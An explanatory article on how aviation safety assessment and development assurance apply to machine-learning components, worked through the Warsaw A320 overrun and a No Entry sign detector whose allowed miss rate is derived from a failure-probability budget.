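# Evidence for validating safety requirements and verifying implementations in systems with machine learning

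## What does it mean to assure a system that contains machine learning?

Civil aviation regulators approve an aircraft only after its manufacturer has shown that its onboard systems do their jobs safely. The manufacturer must supply assurance, which the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) defines as justified confidence that people can rely on a product or service. The need for assurance comes from two linked engineering processes. Safety assessment finds how a system could cause harm and sets limits on how often that may happen. Development assurance is planned, checked development work meant to find and correct errors before they reach the aircraft.

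Some functions that manufacturers now want to install contain machine learning (ML). In ML, engineers run an algorithm that fits a mathematical function to examples, rather than writing the instructions themselves. The fitted function, called the ML model, then performs the task. It is often a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections, each with an adjustable number called a weight. In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) give navigation by camera, obstacle sensing and speech-to-text as examples of functions that conventional programming can hardly support. They expect no change in the European regulation itself, which essentially requires equipment to perform its intended function safely in all foreseeable conditions. The difficulty is showing that a learned function meets this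 requirement.

### Validation and verification

A system can meet its requirements exactly and still contribute to an accident because the requirements were wrong. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. The aircraft had ground spoilers, which are wing panels that rise after touchdown to destroy lift, and thrust reversers, which turn engine thrust forwards. Both were meant for use on the ground, so the A320's automatic systems released them only on certain signs that the aircraft had landed. According to the official accident report, as transcribed by the University of Bielefeld (1996), the spoilers required either a load of at least 6,300 kg on each of the two main landing gear legs or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both. The reversers required the load on both legs.

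At Warsaw the pilot was banking to the right against a crosswind, and the right wheels touched down 770 metres beyond the start of the runway. The left wheels followed nine seconds and 755 metres later. During those nine seconds neither the spoilers nor the reversers would deploy, and the crew could not override the lock-out. The wheel brakes, which depend on wheel speed, took hold about four seconds after the left wheels touched down. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and one of the pilots and a passenger died.

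The spoilers and reversers had worked as required throughout, so verification, which means showing that an implementation meets its requirements, would have found nothing in them to correct. Validation means showing that the requirements themselves are correct and complete. Someone validating the braking requirement would have had to ask whether an aircraft can be on the runway, with its pilots trying to stop, while one leg carries hardly any weight. Testing against the requirement would not have shown that it missed this case. The investigators gave the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident (the approach was fast, the tailwind exceeded the permitted limit and a go-around was still feasible) and described the braking logic as a design feature that affected what the crew could do.

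A requirement written in precise notation can still be wrong. Agogino and colleagues list requirements for a taxiing aircraft in a restricted form of English that software can translate into logic. One is meant to make it very unlikely that the aircraft turns more than 35 degrees, but its inequality is reversed. As written, it requires a heading error of 35 degrees or less to be very unlikely. A tool could correctly verify that a design meets this requirement, and the design would still be useless.

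### What counts as evidence

In the NASA report, evidence consists of an artefact and an assertion about it. The artefact is something produced during development, such as a dataset, a design document, or a file of test results. The assertion is a statement of fact that somebody else can check. Together they must confirm, directly or indirectly, that the product meets its requirements.

A test log becomes evidence when someone attaches a statement that others can check. Suppose a log holds 10,000 lines, each with the name of an image and the answer a network gave. The log alone does not show which requirement the test addressed, what would have counted as a pass, whether the network is the version that will fly, or whether the developers had already trained it on the same images. Someone might attach the statement "version 4.2 missed the sign in 8 per cent of these images, none of which occurs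 in its training data". An independent engineer can then recount the misses and compare the list of test images with the list of training images, and may find that the statement is false.

Much of the evidence for an ML system is indirect. For example, if developers have marked the runway in thousands of images, one useful assertion is that each marked region contains a runway. If true, this removes one reason why the trained network might fail to find runways, but it does not show that the network will find them.

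### From aircraft function to model

Vidot and colleagues describe avionics development as work on three levels: the function the aircraft needs, the systems that provide it, and the items inside those systems. An item is a bounded set of software or hardware that engineers treat as one unit. An ML component is a special kind of item that contains one or more models and the processing before and after them, so the model adds a fourth level, below the items.

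In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) works through all of these for an aircraft emergency braking system adapted from an earlier case study. The system uses a forward-facing camera to detect No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis, and warns the crew if they approach a restricted area.

| Level | In the braking system | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|
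| Aircraft function | Warning the crew near restricted areas | The warning malfunctions at most once in 1,000 flight hours on average |
| System | Camera, ML component, braking controller, flight warning system | The controller sends an alert when the ML component confirms a sign |
| ML component | Image preparation, the network, and a rule that combines its answers | The component fails to confirm a sign in fewer than 2 of 10,000 taxi operations |
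| ML model | The network alone | The network misses a sign in at most 1 image in 10 |

The last two rows are consistent because the component combines the network's answers to twelve successive images and confirms a sign if at least six of them are detections. The network can therefore be much less reliable than the component has to be. In this case, using the network's error rate as the system's would greatly overstate how often the system is wrong.

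At each step down, engineers split the requirements of the level above, make them more specific and assign them to parts. They then check that the new requirements are complete, consistent and traceable to the level above. They refine the description of the surroundings in the same way, from an account of where and when the aircraft will operate to the operational design domain (ODD) of the model, which describes the inputs its developers design it to handle. Some requirements do not come from the level above. For instance, a decision to judge signs from twelve images creates a need for a certain image rate that nobody stated at aircraft level. Engineers call these derived requirements and examine them separately for effects on safety.

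Information also has to pass from the model back up to the system level. If a trained model performs poorly in some conditions, the remedy may be to exclude those conditions from the system's permitted use, which can require revisiting the system's requirements, architecture and safety assessment.

### Training, tuning, testing and freezing

Most current work towards certification concerns offline supervised learning. "Supervised" means that every example comes with its correct answer, or label, and "offline" means that learning ends before the system enters service. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by specialists from the aerospace, railway and car industries, adopts the same restriction as a reasonable first step.

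Developers divide the labelled data into separate portions. The learning algorithm uses a formula to score how far the model's answers on the training data are from the labels, then changes the weights to improve the score. Developers then try the model on the tuning data and use the results to adjust it, including settings that the algorithm does not choose, such as the number of layers or the length of training. They may repeat this process many times. Machine-learning texts call the tuning data the validation set, but this use of "validation" is unrelated to validating requirements.

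Each round of tuning fits the design more closely to the tuning data, so the score on those data gradually stops being a reliable estimate of performance on new inputs. Developers therefore hold back a third portion of the data, the test data, until training and tuning are over. The result on the test data is their first unbiased estimate of generalisation, the model's ability to perform as required on inputs from its ODD that were not used in development.

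When the model passes, its developers freeze it so that its weights and structure no longer change. Engineers then convert it into an executable model for the aircraft's computer, perhaps removing unused connections, and rerun the test data to check whether the conversion changed its behaviour. If data gathered in service later allow an improvement, the developers deliver it as a new frozen model.

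The frozen model will usually differ somewhat from the function that its developers wanted. Delseny and colleagues give several reasons: the developers may have chosen a family of functions that does not include the right one, the training data are only a sample of what can occur, and the training algorithm may not find the best weights even for that sample. Better work reduces these errors, but they are not programming mistakes that an inspector could find in the code and correct.

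### Why conventional software evidence fits badly

Aviation's methods for ordinary software depend heavily on finding such mistakes. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, expects developers to link each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and each line back to a requirement that justifies it. A line with no requirement behind it may make the program do something nobody asked for.

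A learned weight has no such justification. The only explanation for a particular weight being 0.37 is that training produced that value, and the same weight plays some part in the response to every image. Vidot and colleagues conclude that traceability can then no longer demonstrate that the implementation is complete. Agogino and colleagues note that developers can still link each input to a parameter of the ODD when a model's inputs are a few physical quantities, such as airspeed and altitude. Developers cannot readily do this for camera images, whose raw inputs are pixel values.

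Structural coverage, the share of the code that a set of tests has executed, does not separate a thorough set of tests from a trivial one when the code is a neural network. If an ordinary program has a branch that runs only when the landing gear is up, and no test enters that branch, coverage stays below 100 per cent and reveals the missing test. A network's code performs much the same operations for a clear runway, a foggy runway or an empty field. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, observe that a single test case can therefore achieve full coverage. The measure is still useful for the conventional software around the model.

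Both difficulties arise because the detailed specification moves from written requirements into the data. Nobody can write down every way a runway may look through every sensor, in all weathers and at every hour. Vidot and colleagues write that developers instead collect images, perhaps millions of them, and bet that the data will complete the requirement. Each labelled image then specifies one instance of the behaviour the model must show.

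A gap in the training data can do the same damage as a gap in the requirements. The NASA report includes an analysis of a network that guides an aircraft along a runway centreline from camera images. The network's training images were all taken at nine in the morning, and its performance fell sharply after about two in the afternoon, when the light and shadows were different. Inspecting the code would not have revealed the problem, so engineers have to check that the data are correct and complete, as they have always done with requirements.

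Industry committees have been working on this mismatch for some years. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) examined whether existing aerospace standards are compatible with ML development. The proposed remedy is learning assurance, a counterpart of development assurance that covers data, training and trained models. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the joint standard meant to describe it as unfinished.

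### The failure probability of a deterministic model

Delseny and colleagues call learning-based algorithms fundamentally stochastic, in contrast to conventional ones. This is a fair description of training, where chance affects both the examples developers gather and the weights that result. But a frozen model is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same answer, even if that answer is wrong.

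Errors in conventional software are also systematic in this sense, and the aviation guidelines for software deliberately assign them no failure probability. The guidelines rely on rigorous development to find and remove errors, and reserve numerical failure budgets for hardware. Pai acknowledges departing from that practice for learned models. The argument for this is that some errors will remain in a learned model however rigorous the work, so a safety assessment needs a way to count them.

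The randomness comes from the inputs. Let *f* be the frozen model and *X* the set of inputs it can receive, and let Pr<sub>X</sub>(*x*) be the probability that the next input is *x*. Write **1**<sub>f</sub>(*x*) for a marker that equals 1 if the model's response to *x* is incorrect and 0 if it is correct. Then

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr\nolimits_X(x)$$

The formula adds up the probabilities of all the inputs that the model gets wrong. For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum. The formula counts every incorrect response as a failure, whether or not it would endanger anyone.

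Suppose, with invented numbers, that the camera can deliver only three images of a No Entry sign: one in clear light with probability 0.90, one in rain with probability 0.08, and one against a low sun with probability 0.02. The network detects the sign in the first two and misses it in the third. Its failure probability is

$$0 \times 0.90 + 0 \times 0.08 + 1 \times 0.02 = 0.02$$

although no single image gives it a 2 per cent chance of failing. It always succeeds on two of them and always fails on the other.

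If the same aircraft moves to an airport where low sun accounts for a tenth of the images, the failure probability rises to 0.10 without any change to the network. Because the probability depends on both the network and its surroundings, a claim about it means little without a careful description of the ODD and of how often each condition occurs there. Repeated looks at a sign are also of limited help, because an aircraft taxiing into a low sun presents the network with a run of nearly identical images. A network that misses the sign in the first image will probably miss it in the next eleven, so the failure probability of 0.02 for a randomly drawn image is a poor guide to the chance of missing the sign altogether on that taxiway.

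## How do safety assessment and development assurance decide what evidence is needed?

Whether a failure probability of 0.02 is acceptable depends on what happens to the aircraft when the model is wrong. A network that applies the brakes needs different limits and a different amount of evidence from one that draws a map for passengers. In December 2023, the standards body SAE International published a pair of guidelines for working out the limits and the evidence needed. *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers development assurance, including the validation of requirements and the verification of designs, and ARP4761A covers safety assessment.

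The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, does not require applicants to follow the guidelines. Its *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011) recognises the previous edition, ARP4754A, as an acceptable method of development assurance, but applicants may propose others. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) adds explanations to help companies apply the new edition.

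### Grading the severity of failures

Developers begin with a functional hazard assessment (FHA), in which they work out what would happen if each function of the aircraft went wrong. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for large aeroplanes, advises them to do this early and update the assessment as the design develops. The FHA concerns functions rather than equipment, so engineers can do much of it before deciding whether a conventional program or a neural network will perform a function.

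For each function, the engineers consider both loss and malfunction to identify failure conditions, which are states of the aircraft that are caused by one or more failures or errors and affect the aircraft or people. An earlier fault analysis of the emergency braking system that watches for No Entry signs treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function. Pai corrects this, because an alert can also be missing when the braking system and the flight warning system are both available but the network has failed to recognise the sign. An assessment that considered only loss would leave out this malfunction, which is the failure most characteristic of an ML component.

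The engineers then grade how severely each failure condition would affect the aircraft, its crew and other people. They consider the phase of flight, the weather and whether the pilots could notice the problem and respond in time. They also assess combinations of failure conditions, since conditions that are minor or major individually can be hazardous or catastrophic together.

In the braking example, pilots already look for signs while taxiing and the alert is an extra layer of protection, so the assessment classifies both its loss and its malfunction as minor. Pai leaves the system's automatic braking function out of scope. If it were included, engineers would have to consider brakes that come on when they should not, and the same network might then contribute to a more severe failure condition.

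The grade determines a quantitative safety objective (QSO), which is the highest acceptable average probability of the failure condition, and a development assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorous the development work must be. The QSOs and DALs for large aeroplanes are as follows.

| Severity | Typical effects | Highest average probability per flight hour | DAL of the function |
|---|---|---|---|
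| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly reduced safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | Order of 10<sup>−3</sup> | D |
| Major | Significantly reduced margins, or physical distress and possibly injuries | Order of 10<sup>−5</sup> | C |
| Hazardous | Greatly reduced margins, a crew too overloaded to be relied on, or a small number of serious or fatal injuries | Order of 10<sup>−7</sup> | B |
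| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | Order of 10<sup>−9</sup> | A |

The probability is an average over the whole life of an aircraft type. Engineers divide the number of times they expect the condition to occur on all aeroplanes of the type by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly. If a fleet flies 100 million hours, a limit of 10<sup>−9</sup> corresponds to an expected 0.1 occurrences. The FAA allows "on the order of" to mean within a factor of two for major conditions and a factor of three for hazardous and catastrophic ones. Applicants do not have to calculate a probability for minor conditions.

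The figure of 10<sup>−9</sup> dates from the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s the British authorities put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. This gave a target of one per ten million flight hours for all system-related catastrophes combined. They later assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the target, or 10<sup>−9</sup> per flight hour.

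The number is therefore a share of a budget based on rough assumptions. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed with it have proved acceptably safe in service, but those designs also relied on engineering judgement and fail-safe principles. One of these principles is that no single failure, however improbable, may cause a catastrophe. Meeting the number is also not enough if experience shows that the failure condition can occur.

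Small aeroplanes follow separate guidance. Pai takes the braking system's limit from a 2011 FAA circular for these aircraft, which gives the same figure of 10<sup>−3</sup> for minor conditions. For more severe conditions, the circular sets looser limits for lighter aircraft. On a typical single-engine piston aeroplane, a catastrophic failure condition may have a probability on the order of 10<sup>−6</sup>, and DAL C is sufficient. The FAA announced in *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025) that it now also accepts a consensus standard from ASTM International for this category.

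### Why severity sets two targets

The QSO addresses hardware failures, and the DAL addresses errors made during development. A valve or a circuit board may break at any time, and engineers can estimate how often from the record of many similar parts. An error in a requirement or a program is already present in every aircraft when it is delivered. Under the FAA's definitions, an error may cause a failure but is not itself a failure.

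Developers once found most errors by testing a system exhaustively and inspecting it directly. This still works for simple equipment. When a system performs complex functions or exchanges data with many others, engineers either cannot determine all its possible states or cannot test them all. Development assurance compensates for this limit on testing, but it does not estimate how many errors remain.

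Two kinds of DAL are based on the severity of a failure condition. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) explains that ARP4754A introduced one level for functions, which governs work on their requirements, and another for items, which governs development of the hardware or software that implements the functions. An item's level can be lower than its function's if the architecture provides suitable independent protection.

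### Dividing the limits among the parts

The FHA shows what the aircraft must not do, but developers of a camera or a network need requirements for that component. In the preliminary system safety assessment (PSSA), engineers work out how failures of the parts in a proposed architecture could lead to each failure condition.

A common tool is the fault tree, a diagram with the failure condition at the top and its possible causes below. If any one of several causes is enough, the probability of the failure condition is close to the sum of their probabilities. If two causes must occur together, it is the product of their probabilities, provided the causes are independent.

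The FAA gives an example in which a catastrophe requires two failures, one of which can remain hidden. If the hidden failure is present with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the second failure may occur at a rate on the order of 10<sup>−6</sup> per flight hour, since

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-9}$$

If the second part is ten times less reliable, the probability of the hidden failure must fall to 1 in 10,000. Either choice produces requirements on both parts. For instance, if the hidden failure arises at a rate of 10<sup>−5</sup> per hour, keeping its probability at or below 1 in 1,000 requires checking the part about every 100 hours. Each of these numbers later needs evidence, such as reliability data for the parts and proof that the check detects the failure.

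The multiplication is wrong if one event can cause both failures. Engineers therefore look separately for common causes, such as a shared power supply or units installed so close together that one failure damages the next. Failures that an applicant cannot show to be independent count as a single failure. Two identical frozen neural networks that receive the same image give the same answer, so the second copy protects against a broken processor but not against a misread sign.

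In Pai's fault tree, the alert malfunctions if either the flight warning system's indication or the braking controller malfunctions. The controller can malfunction because of a random hardware failure or because the ML component outputs a wrong answer. As ARP4761A recommends, the tree leaves out errors in the conventional software of the controller and the warning system. That software is assigned a development assurance level (DAL), and its developers show that their work meets it. The tree does assign a probability to wrong answers from the ML component, and the calculation yields the component's limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

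### Methods of validation and verification

The developers have to show that the requirements from the PSSA are right and that the finished system meets them. The guidelines offer several methods for each task. The examples below show how these methods could apply to the braking system.

| Task | Method | Possible use in the braking system |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Traceability | Link each requirement on the network to the aircraft requirement behind it |
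| Validation | Analysis | Calculate whether the aircraft can stop in time after an alert |
| Validation | Modelling | Simulate taxi routes on which a sign comes into view unusually late |
| Validation | Test | Measure pilots' reactions to the alert in a simulator |
| Validation | Similarity | Compare the requirements with those of an approved system in similar use |
| Validation | Engineering review | Have specialists look for situations that the requirements omit |
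| Verification | Inspection or review | Confirm that the installed model is the approved version |
| Verification | Analysis | Calculate from parts data whether the hardware meets its limit |
| Verification | Test | Run the executable model on test images, then taxi towards real signs |
| Verification | Service experience | Study the record of the same equipment on other aircraft |

The DAL affects how thoroughly developers must apply these methods, how much they must record and who must do the checking. According to Wilkinson and colleagues' account of ARP4754A, the scope and detail of the development records vary with the function's level. The level also determines where validation must be independent, meaning done by someone other than the requirement's author. The validation plan must identify the activities that require this independence, and review records should name the participants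 and their roles. Verification plans similarly describe how independent the verifiers are of the designers.

Independence matters because people who write a requirement have trouble noticing their own assumptions. The designers of the braking logic that delayed the spoilers at Warsaw could have reviewed it many times without wondering whether an aircraft might roll on one main landing gear leg for nine seconds. A reviewer with a different background, such as a pilot used to landing in crosswinds, is more likely to raise this possibility.

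Similarity and service experience need particular care as evidence. The FAA accepts experience from other aeroplanes only if the applicant shows that it is valid for the proposed installation. Under ARP4754A, a company that reuses an approved system must likewise revalidate its requirements for the new application. For example, a sign detector with a good record at airports in one country may face different lettering, lighting and clutter in another.

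The severity of the failure condition also affects the kind of analysis needed. A minor condition needs no calculation. A calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic condition is extremely improbable, because the data and the method are both uncertain. The applicant also has to justify the assumptions and support the result with engineering judgement.

### How results flow back

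The process described so far works from the aircraft down to its parts, but design choices create derived requirements that must be passed back up. Wilkinson and colleagues write that developers should send these requirements to the system and safety engineers for validation. They add that the work has to be iterative because no known criterion can reliably show that the set of requirements is complete.

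The braking system shows why a technical detail can need a safety review. According to Pai, the number of images on which the component bases its decision follows from the taxiing speed, the detection distance, the pilot's reaction time and the deceleration. At the highest taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), the aircraft travels about 46 metres during the pilot's 3-second reaction time and about 20 metres while braking at the maximum deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. The greatest distance at which the network must detect a sign is 85 metres, which leaves it 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to find the sign. Collecting twelve images in that time requires a rate of about ten per second.

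The image rate required of the camera depends on an assumption about how much time pilots need. If a distracted pilot needs 4 seconds instead of 3, only about 3 metres remain, in which the component receives two images, so the rule that confirms a sign after six detections can't be satisfied in time. Only someone who knows how crews behave can judge whether 3 seconds is reasonable, so the requirement has to go back to the safety assessment.

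Verification results also feed back into the safety assessment. In the final system safety assessment, engineers check the finished system against the original objectives. They replace the budgets in the fault tree with results from tests, analyses and reliability data. They also confirm that each function and item was developed to its assigned DAL. If the hardware meets its limits but the developers skipped some of the required software work, the assessment is incomplete.

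Suppose the trained network misses too many signs when the sun is low. More training may help. If it does not, the developers could exclude low sun from the ODD, but the engineers must then assess what happens when crews taxi without the warning, and how the crew or the system will know that the restriction applies. The developers could instead add a second source of information, such as the aircraft's position on an airport map, which would require a new fault tree and a new search for common causes. They could also give the network's output less authority. A system that only alerts the pilot may have less severe failure conditions than one that brakes, so it may have a looser limit and a lower DAL.

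The DAL can also rise if the engineers discover late in the project that a failure is worse than they had assumed. The developers then need evidence for a stricter level. They can repeat a test, but they may find it much harder to reconstruct who checked thousands of image labels two years earlier. This is a reason to settle the severity before collecting data.

### Should a learned model have a failure probability?

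Conventional software receives a DAL but no QSO. Pai expects regulators to require both for ML components and notes that some regulatory publications already propose linking the QSO to measures of a model's performance.

The main argument for this is that a learned model will still make some errors, however rigorously it is developed. Developers could have complete records showing that they worked to DAL C and still not know whether their sign detector misses 1 sign in 10 or 1 in 10,000. Without a limit derived from the safety assessment, they would also have no principled way to choose an accuracy target for the network.

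The objection is that probability does not suit design errors. ARP4761A recommends that fault trees include only hardware failures, for which engineers know a failure rate. The FAA provides numerical limits only for contributors that are "statistically controllable". It also considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to flight crew errors, so safety assessments already deal with some important causes without a number. Design errors are systematic, so a single one can affect every aircraft in the fleet at once when they meet the same conditions, such as fog. Assigning probabilities to design errors could also encourage developers to accept errors that they might have found and removed.

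Pai replies that fault tree mathematics works with any probability, whatever its origin, and that a frozen model has a well-defined failure probability because its inputs vary. This is correct, but it does not distinguish learned models from ordinary programs. A program with a bug also has a failure probability, which is the chance of receiving an input that triggers the bug. The stronger reason for treating the two differently is that a programmer can usually repair the faulty line, whereas retraining a network to recognise one missed sign may cause it to miss another.

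Pai also replies that the fault tree only specifies the requirement, and that verifying it is a separate task. This defers part of the difficulty. Wilkinson and colleagues interpret ARP4754A to mean that a requirement is valid only if there is some way to verify it. The final assessment will therefore need a measured probability, and the measurement must account for the similarity between successive camera images.

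An average failure probability can hide a rare condition in which the model always fails, which is a problem under the existing rules on weather and other operating conditions. The FAA advises applicants to assume a probability of 1 for encountering a discrete condition the aeroplane is designed for, such as flight on instruments. They may instead use lower figures that the FAA has already accepted, or propose their own, supported by statistically valid data or service experience.

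The hypothetical network that misses every sign against a low sun had an average failure probability of 0.02. If the regulator treated low sun as a condition for which the system is designed, the relevant probability would be 1. Under the guidance, engineers should also account for any dependence between a condition and a failure, and in this case low sun always causes the miss. The rule is stricter for catastrophic outcomes, where a single failure combined with an operating condition is generally unacceptable unless the condition is extremely remote or lies outside the normal flight envelope. A low average failure probability would therefore not make a single network acceptable if it fails in conditions the aircraft will certainly meet.

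A failure probability is therefore a useful addition to the DAL for a learned model, with separate figures for the conditions in which the model is weakest. It is a poor substitute for looking for errors. The argument is also easier to make for a minor failure condition like the one in the braking example than for a catastrophic one, where the limit is a million times lower and very hard to verify by testing.

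Morris and Brat (2025), in *R and D on Complex Autonomous Systems Assurance*, propose careful modifications to the ARP4754B and ARP4761A guidelines for systems that use AI. Taylor (2026), in *New Publication*, announced a report by the European standards body EUROCAE on where both guidelines may need tailoring for new aviation technologies in general. How much evidence each DAL should require for an ML component is unsettled. Agogino and colleagues identify the relevant kinds of evidence but deliberately leave open how much is sufficient and how to determine an ML component's criticality.

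### An earlier study of systems that learn in flight

The FAA had sponsored research on learning systems well before the current work on frozen models. In one such study, carried out by NASA and the manufacturer Honeywell, Wilkinson and colleagues examined adaptive systems, which change their behaviour in operation. Their main example was a flight controller that adjusts its own parameters when the aircraft's response differs from what a reference model predicts, perhaps because a control surface is damaged. They excluded networks that developers train and freeze before operation.

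An adaptive controller is hard to test with ordinary software methods. Its parameters can take infinitely many values, so no set of tests can cover them all. The correct output is also hard to determine because it depends on what the controller has learned so far.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommended that developers build a structured safety case, then derive the system's safety requirements from it, and only then apply software assurance. The requirements should state when the controller may adapt, limit each learned parameter to a known range, and specify a fallback if a parameter leaves that range. To verify them, developers should rely more on mathematical proof and simulation than on testing. They concluded that the central problem was writing correct and complete requirements, and that the regulatory framework needed no major change.

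The FAA never adopted these recommendations as policy. The researchers acknowledged that some of the necessary tools did not yet exist, and they did not finish their comparison with the objectives of the software standard. Their idea of confining each parameter to a safe range adds little for a frozen network, because its weights are all fixed and known before the first flight. The danger they noted for fixed networks is that a network can respond unsafely to inputs in a region that its verification did not cover.

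## How does a limit on failure probability become a requirement on a neural network?

A safety assessment limits how often an aircraft may get into an undesirable state, but the developers of a neural network need a target they can measure, such as the share of images in which the network must find a sign. Pai derives such a target from the limit for the emergency braking system that detects No Entry signs, and knows of no earlier work that does so systematically. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024) had already assessed the same system in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, and Pai corrects their analysis in several places.

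### A budget for missed signs

The system helps prevent two kinds of accident while an aircraft taxis. The aircraft may enter a prohibited area, such as a taxiway meant for traffic in the other direction, or it may roll off the surfaces meant for aircraft and onto a road. No Entry signs mark both kinds of location.

Pre-processing first converts the camera's images to the form used in training. The network then classifies each image by whether it contains a No Entry sign, and a counting rule combines twelve successive results. The braking controller alerts the flight warning system only for a confirmed sign.

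Dmitriev and colleagues treated the counting rule as part of the braking controller and, in effect, the network as the whole ML component. Pai moves the rule into the ML component. The safety limit then applies to confirmed signs, which the rest of the aircraft receives, and the network needs a separate limit.

A malfunction of the alert is a minor failure condition, with a limit of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. The system can either alert when no restricted area is near or fail to alert when one is, but it cannot do both at once. One cause in Pai's fault tree is a wrong answer from the ML component, which has two matching forms, a false confirmation and a failure to confirm a sign that is there. Pai works through only the failure to confirm.

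The earlier assessment allowed a probability of 4 in 10,000 per flight for missed signs. For an average flight of four hours, this is 1 in 10,000 per flight hour, a tenth of the limit on the alert, so most of the limit remains for other causes. The assessment also assumed that an aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight, which gives 2 in 10,000 per sign. Pai applies this figure to each taxi operation, which makes sense if the aircraft meets one sign on the way to the runway and one on the way back.

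The requirement on the component depends on how many signs we assume a flight encounters at airports. If an operator's flights encountered eight signs on average, the same budget would allow the component to miss only 1 sign in 20,000.

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) also sets a limit per use. It uses a hazard assessment and fault tree to limit a runway detector's probability of failure to 1 in 10,000 per approach. The detector works only while the aircraft is approaching to land, which takes a few minutes of each flight, so a limit per flight hour would be hard to compare with test results.

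### From signs to images

The counting rule requires six detections among the twelve answers, in any order, so the component fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more images. To calculate how often this happens, Pai assumes that the network misses each image with the same probability *p*, and that a miss in one image doesn't change the probability of a miss in another.

Under these assumptions, the probability of one particular pattern of seven misses and five detections is *p*<sup>7</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>5</sup>. There are 792 ways to choose which seven of the twelve images are the missed ones, so the probability of exactly seven misses is 792 times as large. Adding the corresponding terms for eight to twelve misses gives the binomial formula for the component's failure probability:

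$$\Pr(\text{sign not confirmed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{12-i}$$

If the network misses 1 image in 10, the terms for seven and eight misses are about 0.000047 and 0.000003, and the others are negligible. The component then fails to confirm about 5 signs in 100,000, a quarter of its budget of 2 in 10,000. The failure probability reaches the budget when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which leaves a margin.

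The threshold of six detections is a design choice. A threshold of five would allow one more miss, so the network could miss up to about 17 per cent of images. A threshold of seven would lower the limit to about 8 per cent.

The formula can allow a network to miss some images even when the limit on failures is very strict. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) suggests that a similar system could need DAL B or A, depending on the aircraft category, if its detections contributed directly to controlling an aircraft autonomously. DAL B corresponds to hazardous failure conditions, whose limit for large aeroplanes is 10,000 times stricter than the limit for minor ones. If the limit on missed signs were tightened by the same factor, to 2 in 100 million, the formula would still let the network miss 3 images in 100.

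The failure probability is roughly proportional to the seventh power of the miss rate *p*, because seven misses have to coincide. Halving *p* therefore cuts the calculated failure probability by a factor of more than a hundred. Almost all of this reduction comes from assuming that the misses are independent.

### The requirements on the component and the network

Pai writes ten requirements. Several state the same condition twice, once as a limit on failures and once as a minimum for successes.

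| Applies to | Requirement | Equivalent form |
|---|---|---|
| ML component | Fail to confirm a sign in fewer than 2 of 10,000 taxi operations | Confirm a sign with a probability of at least 0.9998 |
| ML component | Confirm a sign when at least 6 of 12 images are detections | Reject it when at least 7 are misses |
| Network | Miss a sign with a probability of at most 0.1 per image | Detect it with a probability of at least 0.9 |
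| Network | Miss at most 18.7 per cent of the images in a sequence | |
| Network | Have a generalisation error of at most 0.124 | |
| Network, on test data | Have a false negative rate of at most 0.1 | Have a recall of at least 0.9 |

Recall is the share of the signs present that the network detects, and the false negative rate is the share it misses. The failure condition determines which measure to use. Suppose 500 of 10,000 test images contain a sign. A network that never reports a sign would have an accuracy of 95 per cent, but its recall would be zero and it would never warn a crew.

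The generalisation error is the average penalty for the network's answers over all the inputs it could receive. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this average equals the network's failure probability, as Pai proves. Engineers do not know the true distribution of the images, so they can only estimate this probability from test data. The limit is therefore stricter for the test estimate (0.1) than for the true value (0.124). The difference of 0.024 allows for error in the estimate, and the test must include enough images to keep the error within that margin.

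The limit of 18.7 per cent is harder to interpret. Under the binomial model, a network with a miss rate of 0.1 misses 1.2 of twelve images on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.04. Pai adds these two numbers and divides by twelve to get the limit. Read literally, the limit allows no more than two misses in any sequence. Yet a network that exactly meets the per-image requirement would miss three or more images in about 11 per cent of sequences, even if its misses were independent, and the component would still confirm nearly all of those signs. The limit could usefully warn that misses are clustering, but developers would have to specify how often a sequence may exceed it.

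The numbers also give the software process something definite to check. A minor failure condition leads to DAL D, and *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) argues that a frozen network can meet the existing software standard, DO-178C, at this level. The paper proposes training the network as part of system development, then giving it to the software developers as a set of low-level requirements, the detailed instructions from which programmers write code. DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at DAL D, so the inability to trace individual weights to a purpose is not an obstacle.

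The high-level requirements still need tests at DAL D, and a minimum recall could be one of those requirements.

### Why the earlier assessment allowed more misses

Dmitriev and colleagues arrived at more permissive values. According to Pai, they set the confirmation threshold at five detections and allowed the network to miss up to 19 per cent of images. They used the Poisson distribution for the calculation, although they acknowledged that the binomial would be more precise.

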